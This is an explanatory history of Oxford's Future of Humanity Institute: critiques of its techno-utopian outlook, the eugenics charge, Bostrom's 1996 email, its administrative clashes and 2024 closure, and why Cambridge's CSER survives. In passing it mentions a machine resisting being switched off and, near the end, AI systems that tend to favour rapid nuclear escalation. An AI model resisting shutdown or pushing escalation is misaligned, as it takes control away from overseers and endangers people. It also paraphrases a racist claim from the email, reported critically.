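In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), the CSER philosopher Simon Beard and Émile Torres divided the field's history into three waves. The first grew out of openly transhumanist hopes for the future. The second came from effective altruism and longtermism. The third, which was still forming, drew on a wider range of disciplines and moral views and paid more attention to how complex systems fail.

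FHI belonged mainly to the first two waves. Bostrom and Sandberg had met through a transhumanist email list, and Ord helped found effective altruism. In 2021 FHI moved into Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities.

Cremer and Kemp argued that this history had shaped the research. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they called the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and said it combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which ranks outcomes by total well-being) and a strong form of longtermism, which holds that our choices matter most for their effects on the far future.

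Their first complaint was about definitions. If an existential risk threatens humanity's "potential", researchers need a view of what that potential is before they can say what counts as a risk. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, a peaceful world that never advanced beyond its present technology would count as a disaster. Many people would be content there, but researchers who all want a posthuman future may not notice that they have answered a moral question for everyone else.

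Cremer and Kemp also worried about remedies, because almost any sacrifice today can look small if nearly all value lies in the far future. One of their targets was Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it achieves the right kind of global coordination, and he considered worldwide surveillance as a means of protection. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of ideal futures, to recruit from a wider range of people and to give the public a say in what governments do about the risks.

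People in the field can accept the first of these proposals without giving up much. Posner's case for preventing catastrophes had not counted future generations at all, and in *The Precipice* (2020) Ord appealed to duties towards past generations and people now alive as well as to the size of the future. Bostrom had discussed the dangers of such a surveillance system and stopped short of recommending it.

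The demand for democracy is harder to answer. A public vote can't establish how likely an engineered plague is, and experts should keep estimating that. But FHI's researchers had no special authority on how much privacy people should give up to make such a plague less likely.

Some evidence suggests that people in the circle held different beliefs about the risks from people outside it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended the organisers' conferences were more worried about advanced AI than the other respondents. The survey does not show whether this was because they had thought harder about the problem or because worried people were more likely to attend.

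Oxford's hiring rules were partly to blame for FHI's narrowness, but so were the institute's own short contracts. Sandberg writes that these favoured people who truly loved the work over careerists. They must also have put off people who loved the work but had children to support or no savings.

### The charge of eugenics

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harm AI does today, made a more serious accusation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they grouped seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under an acronym they coined from the movements' initials. They argued that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and that the same ideals now drive the race to build AGI.

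Transhumanism has a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures" among the ways humanity might lose its potential, meaning that people might slowly become less intelligent if the less gifted had more children. He included this danger even though he dismissed it, arguing that IQ scores were rising and that new technology would arrive long before evolution could have much effect.

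James Hughes, who had spoken at FHI's 2008 conference, and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the charge in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the TESCREAL label lumps together movements with different politics and ignores the left-wing tradition within transhumanism, to which Hughes belongs. Defenders of enhancement also distinguish a state that decides who may have children from parents who choose a treatment for themselves.

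Where an idea came from is in any case a poor guide to whether it is right. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists, and they founded much of modern statistics, which Gebru's own field relies on. Whether a machine would resist being switched off has nothing to do with heredity. The accusation has more force against the habit of treating intelligence as the main measure of a mind's worth, because people can pick up a value like that from their teachers without examining it.

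### The 1996 email

In January 2023 the argument turned to a message that Bostrom himself had posted to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. Ough gives the fullest account. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, Bostrom gave as an example a sentence stating that Black people are "more stupid" than white people, and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that this did not mean he disliked Black people or thought it right to treat them badly, and he used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours of posting it.

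Torres found the email. When Bostrom learned that it was about to be published, he released it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January. Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated "this disgusting email". He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, writing only that this was not his area of expertise.

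Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had eugenic motives. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology too, and one former member called it "insensitive".

Oxford suspended Bostrom while the university and the faculty investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing anything for FHI. In August 2023 a university representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. He then returned to his duties.

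This finding establishes how the university viewed Bostrom in 2023, which was the inquiry's only subject. The email is weak evidence of what researchers he hired decades later believed, but it shows what a member of the Extropians list could think acceptable to post there in 1996. Several of FHI's early ideas and one of its first researchers came from that list.

### Two measures of good work

The trouble with the faculty predated the email, since Oxford had stopped FHI from hiring more than two years earlier. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was papers published in prestigious journals and cited by other scholars, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

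While FHI was small and short of money, it had to produce work the faculty valued as well as work it valued itself, which is why its researchers wrote so much about enhancement. The large grants removed that pressure and also let FHI outgrow the faculty that housed it. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

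A department that has to teach the same subjects every year needs continuity, whereas Bostrom wanted to recruit quickly, work with companies and drop a subject when it stopped looking useful. He exaggerated this difference in thinking that the faculty hired one person to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, hired another.

FHI's staff blamed Oxford's bureaucracy for the conflict. An FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took that much work after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg describes FHI's final years as a "gradual suffocation".

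Some of the delays had consequences outside Oxford. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to forecast for the whole world and warn of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The expansion never happened because some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the university found it too difficult to accept. In 2021 the AI governance team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

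Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration before helping to build CSER, gave a different account. After FHI closed, he wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", although he also thought Oxford had behaved badly at points. The offences Ough collected were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill.

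None of this would justify closing an institute. Several FHI staff said relations with the faculty got worse after a new chair, who declined to comment, took over in 2018. But Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing the early 2010s, well before the big grants and the change of chair, so one unsympathetic administration can't be the only cause of FHI's poor relations with its host.

### From the freeze to the closure

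In late 2020 FHI's staff were shocked to learn that they could no longer hire. Ough attributes the decision to the university, but in its closing statement FHI attributed the freeze on hiring and fundraising to the faculty. Former staff told Ough they believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work. Oxford sometimes allowed exceptions, but people left faster than FHI could replace them. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

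FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, the university did not take this well. Its reaction is understandable, because academics fear that donors will press a university to loosen its control over the people they fund.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was unwilling to put effort into communicating with his staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some allies, but somebody passed it on to the faculty. Bostrom thought it well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and estimated that it set FHI back administratively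 by about a year.

Bostrom tried to protect his researchers and himself from administration. He worked late into the night, and a senior operations staff member who stayed for five years said she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. This probably helped him write *Superintelligence*, but it also meant that the one person with the rank to deal with the faculty spent little time doing so, while his administrators sometimes worked days of more than 20 hours to keep the institute running.

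Sandberg accepts part of this criticism. In a section of his history headed "Where we failed", he writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty, and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He also thinks it kept the informal structure of a small group for too long.

FHI's senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university, but most valued the connection with Oxford too much to leave. Some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion. Bostrom's suspension then left FHI with no one to negotiate for it, because the university would discuss the institute's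 future only with its director.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The following March a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the closure was a relief and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

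Oxford has said little in public about why it closed FHI. In a short statement, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after doing so to close FHI, whose contribution it called important. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

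Nearly all the detailed evidence therefore comes from people who worked at FHI, and Ough's article appeared in a magazine that Open Philanthropy helps to fund, according to a disclosure in the article. But some of the evidence counts against the witnesses' own side, which makes it more credible. The two sides also agree on one cause, the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity, which Sandberg mentions when he explains why so much of the 2018 grant remained unspent.

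FHI had millions of pounds and could presumably have paid for more administrators, so a shortage of them does not fully explain the closure. Somebody in the faculty would have had to want that arrangement, and by 2020 FHI had few friends there. In 2005 the faculty had suited a director and a few researchers whose neighbours shared their interests. Bostrom's mistake was to let the institute outgrow the faculty without either winning over his hosts or moving out while he still had the staff and money to do it.

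### Why CSER is still open

CSER has outlasted the older FHI. In August 2026 it was one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023, alongside the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Human-inspired AI. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, has directed CSER since March 2025 and studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the institute's *Sonja Amadae*.

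CSER depends on private donors, as FHI did, but has a wider range of them. For 2019 to 2024 it combined a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity, with matching gifts from individuals and foundations. Some of these donors belonged to the same small circle, but the Grantham Foundation, for instance, funds environmental protection. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had also helped to found, recommended a grant of $1 million. According to FLI's *University of Cambridge* (2023), its support paid for a five-year director's post, which went to Matthew Connelly. He had left by the time Amadae arrived, less than two years later.

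More recently the philanthropist Carl Feinberg, whose respect for Rees had led him to CSER, endowed a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk at the centre. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes the endowment as multi-million-dollar, and the university's *Spotlight on cultivation* attributes the gift to joint work by CSER's directors and university fundraisers. In Oxford, the faculty had stopped FHI from raising money.

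CSER's design explains part of this difference. It began in a research centre that already brought several disciplines together, so it never had to persuade a teaching department that engineers and biologists belonged there. Its three founders did not manage it, and it has changed directors several times without closing. FHI had one director for 19 years, and when Oxford suspended him, nobody else could speak for it. CSER's subjects also suited ordinary academic standards. Its 24 publications in 2022 included papers in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and two of the best known were about extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions.

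However, the host faculty mattered less than this comparison suggests. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future, belonged to the same Oxford faculty and was still open when FHI closed. Ough calls it less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". FHI's difficulties were therefore due in large part to its own conduct. Size may have mattered too. In early 2025 CSER reported a full-time team of fourteen, about a third the size of FHI's at its peak, so with CSER Cambridge has never had to manage such a large or fast-growing group.

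CSER has also survived with a different mix of subjects. AI is one of its main research areas, but the centre also studies biological and environmental dangers, and its new director specialises in nuclear weapons. In 2026 she and her colleagues launched an open textbook and course on the subject. She warned in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* that leaders with perhaps 15 minutes to make a nuclear decision might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation.
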